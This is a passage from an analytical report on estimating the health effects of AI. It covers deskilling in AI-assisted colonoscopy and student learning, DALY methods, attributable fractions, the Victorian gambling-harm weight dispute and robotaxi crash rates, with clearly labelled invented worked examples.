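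*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, is more optimistic. In that study, doctors' unaided detection did not decline after their clinic introduced AI. However, the study lasted three years, so the doctors could have improved for other reasons.

### From missed adenomas to cancers

Colonoscopy is unusually suitable for estimating the consequences of lost skill, because researchers have linked doctors' detection rates to what later happened to their patients. In *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014) studied 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 doctors in California and counted *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between six months and ten years after a colonoscopy. Each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk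 of interval cancer and a 5% lower risk of fatal interval cancer.

The relation compounds, so a six-point fall would raise the risk of interval cancer by about 20% (1 ÷ 0.97⁶ ≈ 1.20) for patients examined without AI. Corley and colleagues found 7.7 interval cancers per 10,000 patients per year, or about 77 over ten years. A 20% increase would add about 15 cancers per 10,000 patients over that period.

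After the change, the Polish clinics examined 648 of 1,382 patients (47%) without AI. At that rate, the lost skill would cause about 7 additional cancers among every 10,000 patients, counting those examined with and without AI.

To count the benefit by the same rules, the evaluator needs to know how much better doctors perform with AI than they did before they first used it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. But doctors in those trials who alternated between working with and without AI may already have lost some of their unaided skill. If so, part of the 8.1-point gain only offsets a loss that AI caused. The table gives the net change in interval cancers per 10,000 patients over ten years, compared with clinics that never adopted AI.

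| Assumed detection rate with AI on | 47% of patients examined without AI | 10% examined without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 36.5% (8.1 points above the original 28.4%) | 2 fewer cancers | 14 fewer |
| 30.5% (8.1 points above the reduced 22.4%) | 5 more | 3 fewer |
| 25.3% (the Polish clinics' own figure) | 11 more | 8 more |

In the middle row, AI prevents more cancers than it causes as long as fewer than about 24% of patients are examined without it. A clinic could therefore turn a net harm into a net benefit by using the AI more consistently, but it would then depend on the AI more.

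These figures rest on several assumptions:

- AI caused the whole six-point fall. The confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points alone gives an increase in risk of anywhere from 5% to 38%.
- A doctor whose rate falls to 22.4% becomes as risky as one whose rate was always 22.4%. The Californian study compared different doctors, not the same doctors at different times.
- Each percentage point matters equally, whether the doctor starts at 15% or 35%.
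- The adenomas that doctors miss without AI, and the extra ones they find with it, are as dangerous as those that separated good Californian doctors from poor ones.
- The Californian results apply to other patients, who have the same underlying risk, and that risk stays constant for ten years.

The third assumption is questionable. Healio's *Improved physician ADR from a baseline of less than 26%* (2025) describes a study by Pilonis and colleagues of 789 Polish doctors. Among doctors who started with detection rates below 26%, the patients of those who improved had 31.8 cancers per 100,000 people per year, compared with 40.7 for the patients of those who did not. Among doctors who started above 26%, improvement made almost no difference, although the estimate was imprecise. If raising detection above 26% has no effect on cancer risk, the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% raises risk by only about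 12%. But AI that raises detection from 28.4% to 36.5% would then prevent no cancers, and the top left figure in the table would change from 2 fewer cancers to 4 more.

The fourth assumption may exaggerate both sides. In the Polish clinics, the number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination before AI to 0.063 after. However, the study was too small to rule out a change of nearly half. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, notes that AI especially improves detection of tiny polyps, and that nobody yet knows whether finding more of them reduces cancer deaths.

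For the last assumption, the type of examination is probably not a serious problem. The clinics in the deskilling study examined patients for diagnosis, while the Californian rates came from screening, but *All Exam ADR Performs Similarly to Screening ADR* (Anderson, 2025) summarizes evidence that a rate based on all examinations predicts later cancer about as well as one based on screening alone. The underlying risk matters more. Patients of the doctors whom Pilonis and colleagues studied had only about 2 to 4 cancers per 10,000 per year. The Hospitalist describes another study, of patients whose colonoscopies had found nothing, in which the rate was 1.79 per 10,000 for patients of doctors above the median detection rate and 3.10 for patients of those below it. With risks like these, every number in the table would shrink by roughly half or more.

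The calculation therefore cannot show whether AI-assisted colonoscopy does more good than harm. It does show that an evaluator most needs to know how the same doctors perform with AI compared with before they had it. To measure this, a trial would have to include some clinics that never switch the AI on.

### Learning with AI and taking the test without it

Unlike doctors with 28 years' experience, students and trainees who rely on AI may never acquire the skill at all. Psychologists have found that practice that feels harder often produces more lasting learning, so an AI system that makes practice easier may also make the learning less durable.

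Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand high school students. The trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a school in Turkey in the fall of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practiced math with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutor the researchers had instructed to protect learning, for instance by giving hints instead of solutions. A third group had no AI.

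| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% higher | No statistically detectable difference |

Practice grades alone would have made the ordinary chatbot look like a success. They would also have exaggerated the value of the tutor, since students who used it did more than twice as well in practice but only about as well in the end as those who had never used AI. Asking the students would not have helped much, because those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

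Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a smaller experiment with adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant.

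How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they worked. The four people who asked for code and pasted it in were the quickest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who repeatedly asked the AI to find and fix their mistakes, took 31 minutes and averaged 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. The two who generated the code first and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

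The biggest gap in the quiz was in finding errors in code, which is worrying because programmers need that skill to check code written by AI. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. But participants took the quiz immediately after a single short session and were told to work as fast as possible. A programmer with a month to learn Trio might catch up, and one who never needs Trio again has lost little.

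Randomized studies have produced mixed results. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test. Those who had used an assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. In a trial by Barcaui, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found modest, marginally significant signs of lasting gains when AI tutoring was part of a program that required students to master each exercise. How a product is designed and used probably matters more than whether people use AI at all, so evaluators should be wary of applying results from one chatbot to another.

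### Evidence from millions of math problems

These trials are too small and short to show what has happened to students in general. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, in which the student must manipulate a plot on the screen. Anything that affected both kinds equally, such as weaker students or a new curriculum, would cancel out.

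Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. On a separate college placement test, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% when they were supervised but rose by 85% when they were not.

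If students had previously answered 70% of the word problems correctly, these changes would put their scores at about 64% with supervision and 81% without. A college that relied on the unsupervised test would conclude that its students were improving.

The study is much larger than the trials, but its key result is less certain than that suggests. The supervised estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe who used AI, and they measured study time and later knowledge in different datasets. They infer that students who let AI do their practice learned less. That is the most natural explanation for the contrast between the two kinds of test, and it agrees with the Turkish trial, but part of the decline could be due to something else that made word problems harder relative to graph problems.

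### Declines that workplace figures miss

Unlike students, who take exams, experienced professionals rarely have to demonstrate their skills without their usual tools, so a decline can go unnoticed for longer. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) call such effects "asymptomatic", meaning changes in behavior that do not appear in standard performance measures. They spent a year studying 42 people who worked with an AI system for planning radiation treatment at a North American hospital group. The system proposed a dose for each patient, which clinicians could review and adjust.

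The system was a success by the hospital's usual measures. Planning became 15% faster, the plans improved and clinicians reported more confidence. After a few months, however, some clinicians began to say their intuition was "rusting", that they approved plans too quickly, or that they accepted suggestions without knowing why the system had made them. Some feared losing their hands-on skills.

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that expertise was eroding, but their evidence comes mainly from interviews, workshops and sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked. These methods are good for discovering a problem that nobody had thought to measure, but poor for establishing its size. A clinician who says that her intuition is rusting may be right, or she may just be less sure of herself now that she can compare herself with the system. To find out, someone would have had to ask the clinicians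 to plan treatments without the system at the start and end of the year.

The Polish clinics could detect a change because their system was off on certain days. A clinic that leaves its AI on for every patient has no record of what its doctors can do alone. It could still watch for early signs of lost skill, such as doctors spending less time reviewing each suggestion or changing fewer of them. These signs are ambiguous, since doctors may also approve suggestions faster because the AI has improved. Occasional tests that include a suggestion with a known error, and put no patient at risk, would show more directly whether clinicians are still checking.

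### Skills that have no conversion to health

The colonoscopy calculation is possible because doctors do the same task thousands of times, pathologists can confirm their findings, and cancer registries record patients' outcomes. Writing and reasoning have no comparable tasks, checks, or records. A student who writes worse essays may become a worse lawyer, choose a different career, or do equally well with AI for the rest of her life. Nobody has established how many healthy years a person loses for each point on an essay test, and the answer would surely depend on the person's job and on what the test measured. Without such an estimate, a 17% lower mathematics grade can't be meaningfully converted into a health loss.

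An evaluator can still report the loss in its own units, most simply as an unaided test score compared with that of similar people who did not use AI. The test should be supervised, because in an early pilot of the programming experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The test should also come some weeks after the practice and include unfamiliar problems, since people can briefly score well on a familiar exercise without having learned much. If people use the skill to supervise AI, the test should include mistakes that the AI actually makes.

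*Recovery time* is how long people need to regain their earlier performance once they stop using AI. Two groups might both score 10% lower on the first day without it, but if one recovers in a week and the other takes a year, the second has lost far more. To measure recovery time, an evaluator would test people several times after removing the AI. The Norwegian trial comes closest to this, but its results cover the whole period after removal, so they cannot show how quickly any recovery happened. For people who never acquired the skill, the equivalent is the training time they would need to match people who learned without AI.

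Performance during outages shows how much the lost skill matters. Suppose a company's lawyers review 100,000 contracts a year, and their AI system is unavailable for 1% of them. Before the lawyers used AI, they missed a serious problem in 2% of contracts. When they work without it now, the rate is 3%. They review 1,000 contracts a year during outages, so the lost skill causes 10 additional misses. If the AI reduces the rate from 2% to 1% in the other 99,000 contracts, it prevents 990 misses.

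In this example, the harm from deskilling is small compared with the benefit, but that could change as the older lawyers retire. If their successors never learned to review contracts alone and missed a problem in 20% of them, the same outages would cause 180 additional misses a year, and an outage lasting a month would cause about 1,500.

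## Converting different harms into healthy years lost

An evaluator who measures several effects of AI may find 7 additional cancers per 10,000 patients, 2.7 million more lonely people and 10 missed problems in contracts. Nobody can add these numbers or tell from them which effect is largest. Researchers who compare diseases had the same difficulty with malaria, blindness and back pain, so they convert each into *disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs), where one DALY is one lost year of healthy life.

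### The two parts of a DALY

A disease can cost people healthy years by killing them or by making them ill, so the total has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost are the number of deaths multiplied by the years each person would otherwise have lived. Years lived with disability are the time people spend ill multiplied by a disability weight, which runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). If one woman dies with 40 years left and another lives for 10 years with an illness whose weight is 0.2, the total is 40 + 2 = 42 DALYs.

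The best-known DALY figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), an international project whose latest round is Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025), *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*. For most mental disorders, GBD researchers divide the cases by severity and multiply each group by its own weight, according to *Global, regional, and national burden of 12 mental disorders in 204 countries*. Recent rounds have used 0.145 for a mild depressive episode, 0.396 for a moderate one and 0.658 for a severe one. An evaluator who knows only that a chatbot caused 1,000 cases of depression can't convert them to DALYs without knowing how severe they were, because a year of severe depression counts for more than four times as much as a year of mild depression.

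The weights are judgments, and researchers have changed how they collect them. For the 1996 study, a panel of ten health experts evaluated 483 health states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Critics objected to relying on such a small group, and the latest weights are based on answers from more than 60,000 members of the public in many countries.

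Respondents choose the healthier of two imaginary people with different conditions. The more they agree, the more the conditions must differ in severity. *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015* reports that researchers used such answers to produce weights for 235 health states in the 2015 round. To set the weights relative to death, researchers also ask some respondents to compare a program that prevents deaths with one that prevents a larger number of illnesses.

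Different populations can rate the severity of the same condition quite differently. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* describes a 2019 survey of 37,318 people that closely followed the GBD method. The weights ranged from 0.004 for mild anemia to 0.707 for an untreated spinal cord injury at the neck. For 55 of 226 conditions, the Japanese and GBD weights differed by more than a factor of two. Choosing one set of weights over the other could therefore double or halve an evaluator's result, even with perfect data on how many people were ill.

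The first GBD studies relied on two further judgments, that a year in early adulthood counts for more than a year in infancy or old age and that future years should be discounted by 3% annually, as economists often do with money. GBD researchers dropped both in the 2010 round, so a healthy year now counts the same at 8 and at 80. Discounting makes a large difference when comparing short illnesses with deaths. At 3%, a death with 70 years remaining counts as only about 29 lost years, while a six-month illness this year counts for almost as much as it would without discounting.

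### Attributing part of a disease to AI

A large enough trial would give the number of extra cases directly. More often, an evaluator has the total number of people with a disease and an estimate of how much an exposure raises the risk. The *attributable fraction* is the share of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure:

p(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Here p is the share of the population exposed, and RR is the *relative risk*, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else. If 40% of people use a chatbot and it raises their risk of depression by 5%, p is 0.40 and RR is 1.05. The fraction is 0.02 ÷ 1.02, or about 2%.

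Counting cases among 1,000 people whose risk without the chatbot would be 10% gives the same result. The 600 non-users have 60 cases, and the 400 users have 42 instead of 40. Without the chatbot, two of the 102 cases, about 2%, would not have occurred. Multiplying this fraction by the DALYs lost to depression in the whole population gives the attributable burden.

The formula is only correct if RR measures cause and effect. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, lonely people were more likely to use a chatbot heavily, but heavy use had no effect on loneliness. With p = 0.18 and RR = 4.6, the formula still attributes 39% of loneliness to the chatbot, or 78 of the 200 lonely people. Adjusting RR for people's earlier loneliness would help, but this version of the formula isn't exact for an adjusted RR, so the evaluator should instead multiply the share of lonely people who used the chatbot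 heavily by (RR − 1) ÷ RR.

A relative risk (RR) below 1 gives a negative fraction, which is a benefit, and different levels of use can have opposite effects. Suppose 30% of people use a chatbot lightly, with an RR of 0.98, and 10% use it heavily, with an RR of 1.20. The evaluator replaces p(RR − 1) with the sum for both groups, 0.30 × (−0.02) + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.014, which gives a fraction of 1.4%. Counting only the heavy users would give 2.0%.

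GBD researchers calculate attributable burdens only for risk-outcome pairs that meet a standard of evidence. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, from the 2017 round, covers 476 pairs with "convincing or probable evidence of causation". *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* reports that 12 of those pairs no longer met the standard in the 2019 round, while 47 new pairs for existing risks did. AI use is not among the 88 risk factors in the latest round, and chatbot trials so far are probably too small and short to qualify it. An evaluator can still use the same arithmetic, but should state that the evidence falls short of the usual GBD standard.

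### Why "no AI" may be the wrong baseline

An attributable burden also depends on the exposure level the evaluator treats as ideal. GBD researchers use the *theoretical minimum-risk exposure level*, the level at which the population's risk would be lowest. *The burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors by voivodship in Poland* lists it as one of four inputs, along with actual exposure, relative risk, and the deaths and illness from each outcome. The ideal level is zero for tobacco smoke but higher for sodium, because people need some salt.

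The minimum for chatbots could be zero or some moderate amount of use. The table shows an invented case.

| Level of use | Share of people | Yearly risk of depression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5.2% |
| Moderate | 50% | 5.0% |
| Heavy | 10% | 5.4% |

Suppose 51,200 people in a population of 1 million become depressed. If nobody used AI, the number would be 52,000, so AI prevents 800 cases. If everybody used AI moderately, which is the level of use with the lowest risk, the number would be 50,000, or 1,200 fewer than the actual total. Of those 1,200 extra cases, 400 are among heavy users and 800 are among people who don't use AI. A headline that blamed AI for 1,200 cases of depression would therefore be wrong, because AI reduces the total number of cases in this population.

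Nobody knows the minimum-risk level of AI use, and it may vary by outcome, since an amount that relieves loneliness could be enough to weaken a trainee's skills. *What causes the burden of stroke in Scotland?* set its own minimum-risk level for social and economic circumstances, using earlier research and the pattern in its data, because GBD studies offered none. A pattern in chatbot data would be hard to trust because of self-selection. A realistic comparator is also more useful for most decisions, since a developer choosing whether to release a feature cannot bring everyone's use to the ideal level.

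### An invented comparison of depression and deaths

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and over a year it raises each user's risk of a six-month mild depressive episode by 0.1 percentage points. It also gives dangerous answers that lead to the deaths of 100 people who would each have lived another 70 years. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the disability weight.

- Depression: 500,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 years × 0.145 = 36,250 healthy years
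- Deaths: 100 × 70 years = 7,000 healthy years

The depression accounts for about five times as many healthy years lost as the deaths, although nobody could trace any individual episode to the chatbot. The two losses would be equal if the extra risk were 7,000 ÷ (500,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.145), or about 0.019 percentage points, which is one additional episode for every 5,200 users.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed. The two alternative weights are roughly the ends of GBD's uncertainty range for mild depression.

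| Change | Years lost to depression | Years lost to deaths | Break-even extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36,250 | 7,000 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 50 million users | 3,625 | 7,000 | 1 in 520 |
| Extra risk of 0.01 points | 3,625 | 7,000 | 1 in 5,200 |
| Episodes last three months | 18,125 | 7,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Disability weight of 0.10 | 25,000 | 7,000 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Disability weight of 0.21 | 52,500 | 7,000 | 1 in 7,500 |
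| 1,000 deaths | 36,250 | 70,000 | 1 in 520 |
| 30 years left at death | 36,250 | 3,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 3% discounting | 36,000 | 2,900 | 1 in 12,000 |

Uncertainty about the weight or the length of an episode could change the result by a factor of about two. The estimate of extra risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and it is the hardest input to measure. The trial in the earlier example needed about 750,000 people in each group to detect a rise of 0.1 points, and detecting the break-even rise would take about 20 million. An evaluator will therefore seldom know for certain which loss is larger. Experts can still use the break-even figure to consider a more specific question, whether one extra episode per 5,200 users is plausible.

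The example so far includes only harms. If 5% of the users, or 25 million people, would have had a mild depressive episode anyway, the chatbot could offset the entire loss of 36,250 healthy years by shortening those episodes by less than four days on average. A benefit of that size would be about as hard to establish as the harm.

### Harms without a disability weight

Global Burden of Disease (GBD) researchers assign disability weights to diseases and injuries, so they have none for loneliness, dependence on a chatbot or lost autonomy. An evaluator can link such a harm to a disease that has a weight, survey people to estimate a new weight, or measure the loss of well-being directly.

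These methods can be tried on the main result of the experiment that paid people to stop using AI, which implied about 2.7 million fewer lonely people per 100 million users, with a range of 0.3 million to 4.8 million. This example makes the bold assumption that ordinary use causes this much loneliness throughout the year, although the break lasted only two weeks. The assumptions in the table are also invented.

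| Method | Assumption | Healthy years lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a disease | 5% of the newly lonely have a six-month mild depressive episode | 9,800 (1,100 to 17,400) |
| New disability weight | Loneliness has a weight of 0.01 | 27,000 (3,000 to 48,000) |
| Well-being | Loneliness lowers life satisfaction by half a point out of 10 | 225,000 (25,000 to 400,000) |

The highest estimate is 23 times the lowest because the methods count different things. One method links loneliness to depression, which has an established weight, but this leaves out people who are lonely without becoming ill and requires evidence that loneliness causes the depression. A new weight for loneliness itself would include milder unhappiness, but the standard survey question is poorly suited to loneliness. If people are asked whether a lonely man or a man with slight hearing loss is "healthier", they may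 reasonably answer that loneliness isn't a health problem at all.

A *wellbeing-adjusted year* is one point on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction, for one person for one year. The British Treasury has accepted this measure for judging public policies since 2021. Its advantage is that a single answer can reflect company, boredom, free time and illness together, so benefits count automatically. To convert points to healthy years, the evaluator must decide how many points a healthy year contains. The table uses six, which assumes that a healthy person typically answers 8 and that a life no better than death would score 2. If such a life scored 0 instead, a healthy year would contain eight points and the loss would be 169,000 years instead of 225,000.

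The method can also turn a tiny survey effect into a large loss. Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users found a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations through less time spent with people. If one standard deviation is two points of life satisfaction, a loss of that size among 100 million people comes to 670,000 healthy years, the same as 9,500 deaths of people with 70 years left to live. A slight bias in who answered the survey could produce the whole figure. The two-week experiment found no significant change in broader well-being, which is a reason to doubt the last row of the table.

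All three methods may miss lost autonomy. A man who lets an assistant choose his job, his apartment and his holidays may be healthy and say he is satisfied. Whether he has lost something depends on what makes a life go well, and respondents can't settle that by comparing people's health. The evaluator can report how many users hand over such decisions and how easily they could take them back, without converting either measure to healthy years lost.

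Creating new weights is more promising for dependence, because it resembles conditions that already have weights, such as alcohol dependence. Gambling researchers have tried this, and their experience shows that much can go wrong.

### Gambling harm in Victoria

*Assessing gambling-related harm in Victoria* (Browne, Langham and colleagues, 2016) estimated how many healthy years adults in the Australian state lose to gambling. The study first surveyed 4,136 people affected by their own or someone else's gambling, using a checklist of 73 possible harms. The survey also included the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a questionnaire that sorts gamblers into non-problem, low-risk, moderate-risk and problem groups.

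The researchers then turned 798 people's answers into short descriptions. One described a low-risk gambler who felt distressed and had less spending money and reduced savings. Each of 786 people, including 51 professionals such as counselors, placed six descriptions on a scale from death to perfect health, with other conditions marked for comparison. For each description, they also imagined having ten years to live and said how much of that time they would give up to avoid the harms. The researchers averaged these judgments and multiplied them by the number of gamblers in each group.

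| Group | Weight | Adults in Victoria | Healthy years lost in a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk gamblers | 0.13 | 391,206 | 51,082 | 50% |
| Moderate-risk gamblers | 0.29 | 122,667 | 35,099 | 35% |
| Problem gamblers | 0.44 | 35,415 | 15,494 | 15% |

The total was 101,675 healthy years lost, about two-thirds of the burden of major depression in the state. Half of it fell on low-risk gamblers, as in the prevention paradox. The estimate leaves out suicides and other deaths, because no reliable data linked them to gambling. It also leaves out the 16,230 years lost by people harmed by someone else's gambling, which the researchers estimated separately.

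The weight for low-risk gamblers, 0.13, looks too high. It is almost as large as the weight for mild depression, even though Browne and colleagues counted the third of low-risk gamblers in their survey who reported no harm as having lost nothing. The average for the rest must therefore have been about 0.20, which is higher than the weight for a mild depressive episode. This is hard to believe, because the most common complaints in this group included reduced savings.

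How the researchers collected the judgments may explain part of this. Every description of a gambler opened with the statement that gambling was affecting the person's quality of life, which probably discouraged answers of zero. Some members of the public also seem to have misread the second task, since their two sets of answers pointed in opposite directions. Giving less weight to inconsistent raters changed the results by less than 0.03. That is a small change for problem gamblers, but it is up to a quarter of the low-risk weight. The professionals gave low-risk gamblers a weight of 0.09, and the public gave them 0.14.

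### The dispute over low-risk gamblers

Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, objected to the claim that low-risk gamblers bear most of the harm. They argued that researchers had misclassified some gamblers, confused behavior with harm, and set the threshold for harm too low. Yes-or-no checklists also understate harm among the worst affected, because a person who pays one bill late gets the same mark as someone who pays late every month.

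Browne and Rockloff (2017) replied in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling* that harm comes in degrees and needs no threshold. The people who judged the descriptions could answer zero if they thought a harm was trivial, and Browne and Rockloff preferred to trust those judgments rather than let researchers decide in advance which harms are real. They accepted that stigma and the question's framing might have inflated the weights for milder cases, but thought the bias would have to be very large to change their conclusion.

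In the Victoria figures, if the other weights stayed the same, the low-risk weight would have to fall from 0.13 to below 0.09 before moderate-risk gamblers bore more of the burden than low-risk gamblers, and to below 0.04 before problem gamblers did. With the professionals' weights for all three groups, low-risk gamblers would still bear 44% of the burden.

*Opportunity Cost and Gambling* (Delfabbro, King and Georgiou, 2020) then examined the harms that low-risk gamblers had reported. Six of the ten most common involved substituting one activity for another, such as saving less, spending less on other recreation, exercising less or seeing less of other people. Someone who goes to a football match alone every week also has less money and time for family, but few would call that a harm. Delfabbro and colleagues distinguished these substitutions from putting gambling ahead of essentials, such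 as paying bills, and from clear damage, such as losing sleep over gambling debts. They would keep the substitutions in surveys but count them only if the person considered them at least a moderate problem.

This objection applies to AI because many of the suspected harms of chatbots are also substitutions, such as an evening spent at home instead of with friends. If an evaluator describes such an evening to strangers as a harm and asks how bad it is, the strangers may well give it a weight even if the user is content. Browne and Rockloff conceded that a balanced account of mild harm would have to include the benefits of gambling, which nobody had yet done.

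In a later study, *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility*, Browne, Russell and colleagues (2022) asked 2,603 Australian gamblers about their own health rather than using imagined lives. They compared gamblers with and without gambling problems after weighting the groups to make them more alike and adjusting for mental disorders, smoking, drinking and other differences.

| Group | Weight from imagined cases (2016) | Loss in gamblers' own health (2022) | Share of burden, 2016 | Share of burden, 2022 |
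|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk gamblers | 0.13 | 0.005 (not significant) | 50% | 15% |
| Moderate-risk gamblers | 0.29 | 0.051 | 35% | 53% |
| Problem gamblers | 0.44 | 0.099 | 15% | 33% |

The new total for Victoria was 19,700 healthy years lost, about a fifth of the earlier one. For low-risk gamblers, the margin of error runs from a gain of about 4,000 years to a loss of about 10,000. Browne and colleagues warn against directly comparing the sizes of the two sets of weights. Their health questionnaire covers pain and physical ability, which even serious gambling problems may not affect, so the new weights could be too low.

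The same researchers repeated the analysis with a questionnaire specifically about harm. With this one, even the least affected group had significantly worse health, by 0.020. The total burden was nearly identical, and this group accounted for 42% of it. Mild harm therefore seems to be real, but fewer people suffer it than the low-risk label suggests. With either questionnaire, about two-thirds of the burden fell outside the most severe group. These results support the claim that most of the loss falls on people other than problem gamblers, but not the claim that low-risk gamblers suffer half of it.

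An evaluator weighting chatbot dependence should probably use both methods. Descriptions should include what people gain from the chatbot as well as what they lose, without stating that their lives have become worse. If strangers assign a substantial loss to a group that is as healthy as similar non-users, the evaluator should report the disagreement rather than choose the more striking figure.

### What a DALY leaves out

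A DALY measures lost health, so pleasure, free time, money and knowledge do not count unless they affect health. An evaluator who reports only DALYs will therefore miss the benefit of a chatbot that saves 500 million people an hour a week and the harm of one that leaves students worse at writing.

A total also doesn't show how the loss is spread. The 36,250 years in the invented example could come from 500,000 mild depressive episodes or from about 520 deaths of people who each had 70 years left to live, and many people would object to treating these as equal. The total doesn't show whether the people affected chose the risk, were already badly off, or will recover. The evaluator should report the number of people and the severity of each outcome next to the total so that readers can judge for themselves.

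### Comorbidity and uncertain causes

People who become depressed often have another illness already (*comorbidity*). Adding the weights of two illnesses can overstate the loss and could even give a total above 1, which would mean a state worse than death. GBD researchers instead multiply the fractions of health that remain with each illness. Someone with an illness that has a weight of 0.20 keeps 0.80 of full health, and mild depression reduces that to 0.80 × 0.855 = 0.684. The depression therefore takes away 0.116 of full health, rather than its full weight of 0.145. If everyone who became depressed in the invented example already had an illness with a weight of 0.20, the loss would fall from 36,250 to 29,000 years.

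Comorbidity also makes it harder to isolate the effect of one condition. *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year* reports that GBD researchers have estimated the severity of people's depression using surveys that also record general health and many other conditions, 156 of them in one American survey. In the 2022 gambling study, the loss for problem gamblers was 0.137 before the researchers adjusted for mental disorders and other characteristics, and 0.099 afterward. The first figure is too high if depression led people to gamble, but the second is too low if gambling made them depressed. The cause could also run in either direction with chatbots, so the evaluator's range should include both the adjusted and unadjusted estimates unless better evidence rules one out.

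Evaluators usually combine uncertainties by having a computer draw a plausible value for every input, calculate the total, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the totals forms the 95% interval. Suppose the extra risk of depression measured in a trial is 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.25. If the other inputs are fixed, the total ranges from a gain of about 18,000 healthy years to a loss of about 91,000.

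Replacing the negative values with zero, on the grounds that a chatbot is unlikely to prevent depression, would count only the errors that make the chatbot look harmful. If an equally precise trial had found no effect, this replacement would still produce an average loss of about 11,000 years.

A trial's range covers chance, but observational evidence also leaves doubt about whether the chatbot causes the harm at all. GBD intervals largely exclude this doubt, because researchers decide whether a link meets their standard before estimating its size. For AI, the evaluator can include the doubt by setting the effect to zero in some of the draws. If the evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that the link is causal, the expected loss in the example is 0.4 × 36,250 = 14,500 years. That figure is useful for comparing options, but the evaluator should report it with the 60% chance of no loss, because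 the estimated loss is 36,250 years if the link is causal and zero if it is not.

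## Crashes avoided and walking lost with automated vehicles

Automated cars are the most complete example so far of an AI technology with both a headline safety gain and a diffuse behavioral harm. They reduce crashes, but some people get less exercise because they ride instead of walking or cycling. Researchers have converted both effects into years of healthy life for the San Francisco Bay Area.

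The safety gain has received more attention than the loss of walking. *Holding the keys to health* (Dean, Wray and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 43 sources on how automated vehicles could affect health. Of these, 37 discussed road safety and 20 discussed lifestyle, which includes how people choose to travel. Nearly all the sources expected fewer injuries, but they disagreed about physical activity.

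### How often robotaxis crash

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs self-driving taxis, or robotaxis, in several American cities. On September 24, 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. They had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. They also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

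Waymo's more detailed data, which run to March 2026, show 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.91 for human drivers. The human figure comes from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. It also includes a correction for unreported crashes, assumed to be 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 73% instead of 82%. The method follows a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

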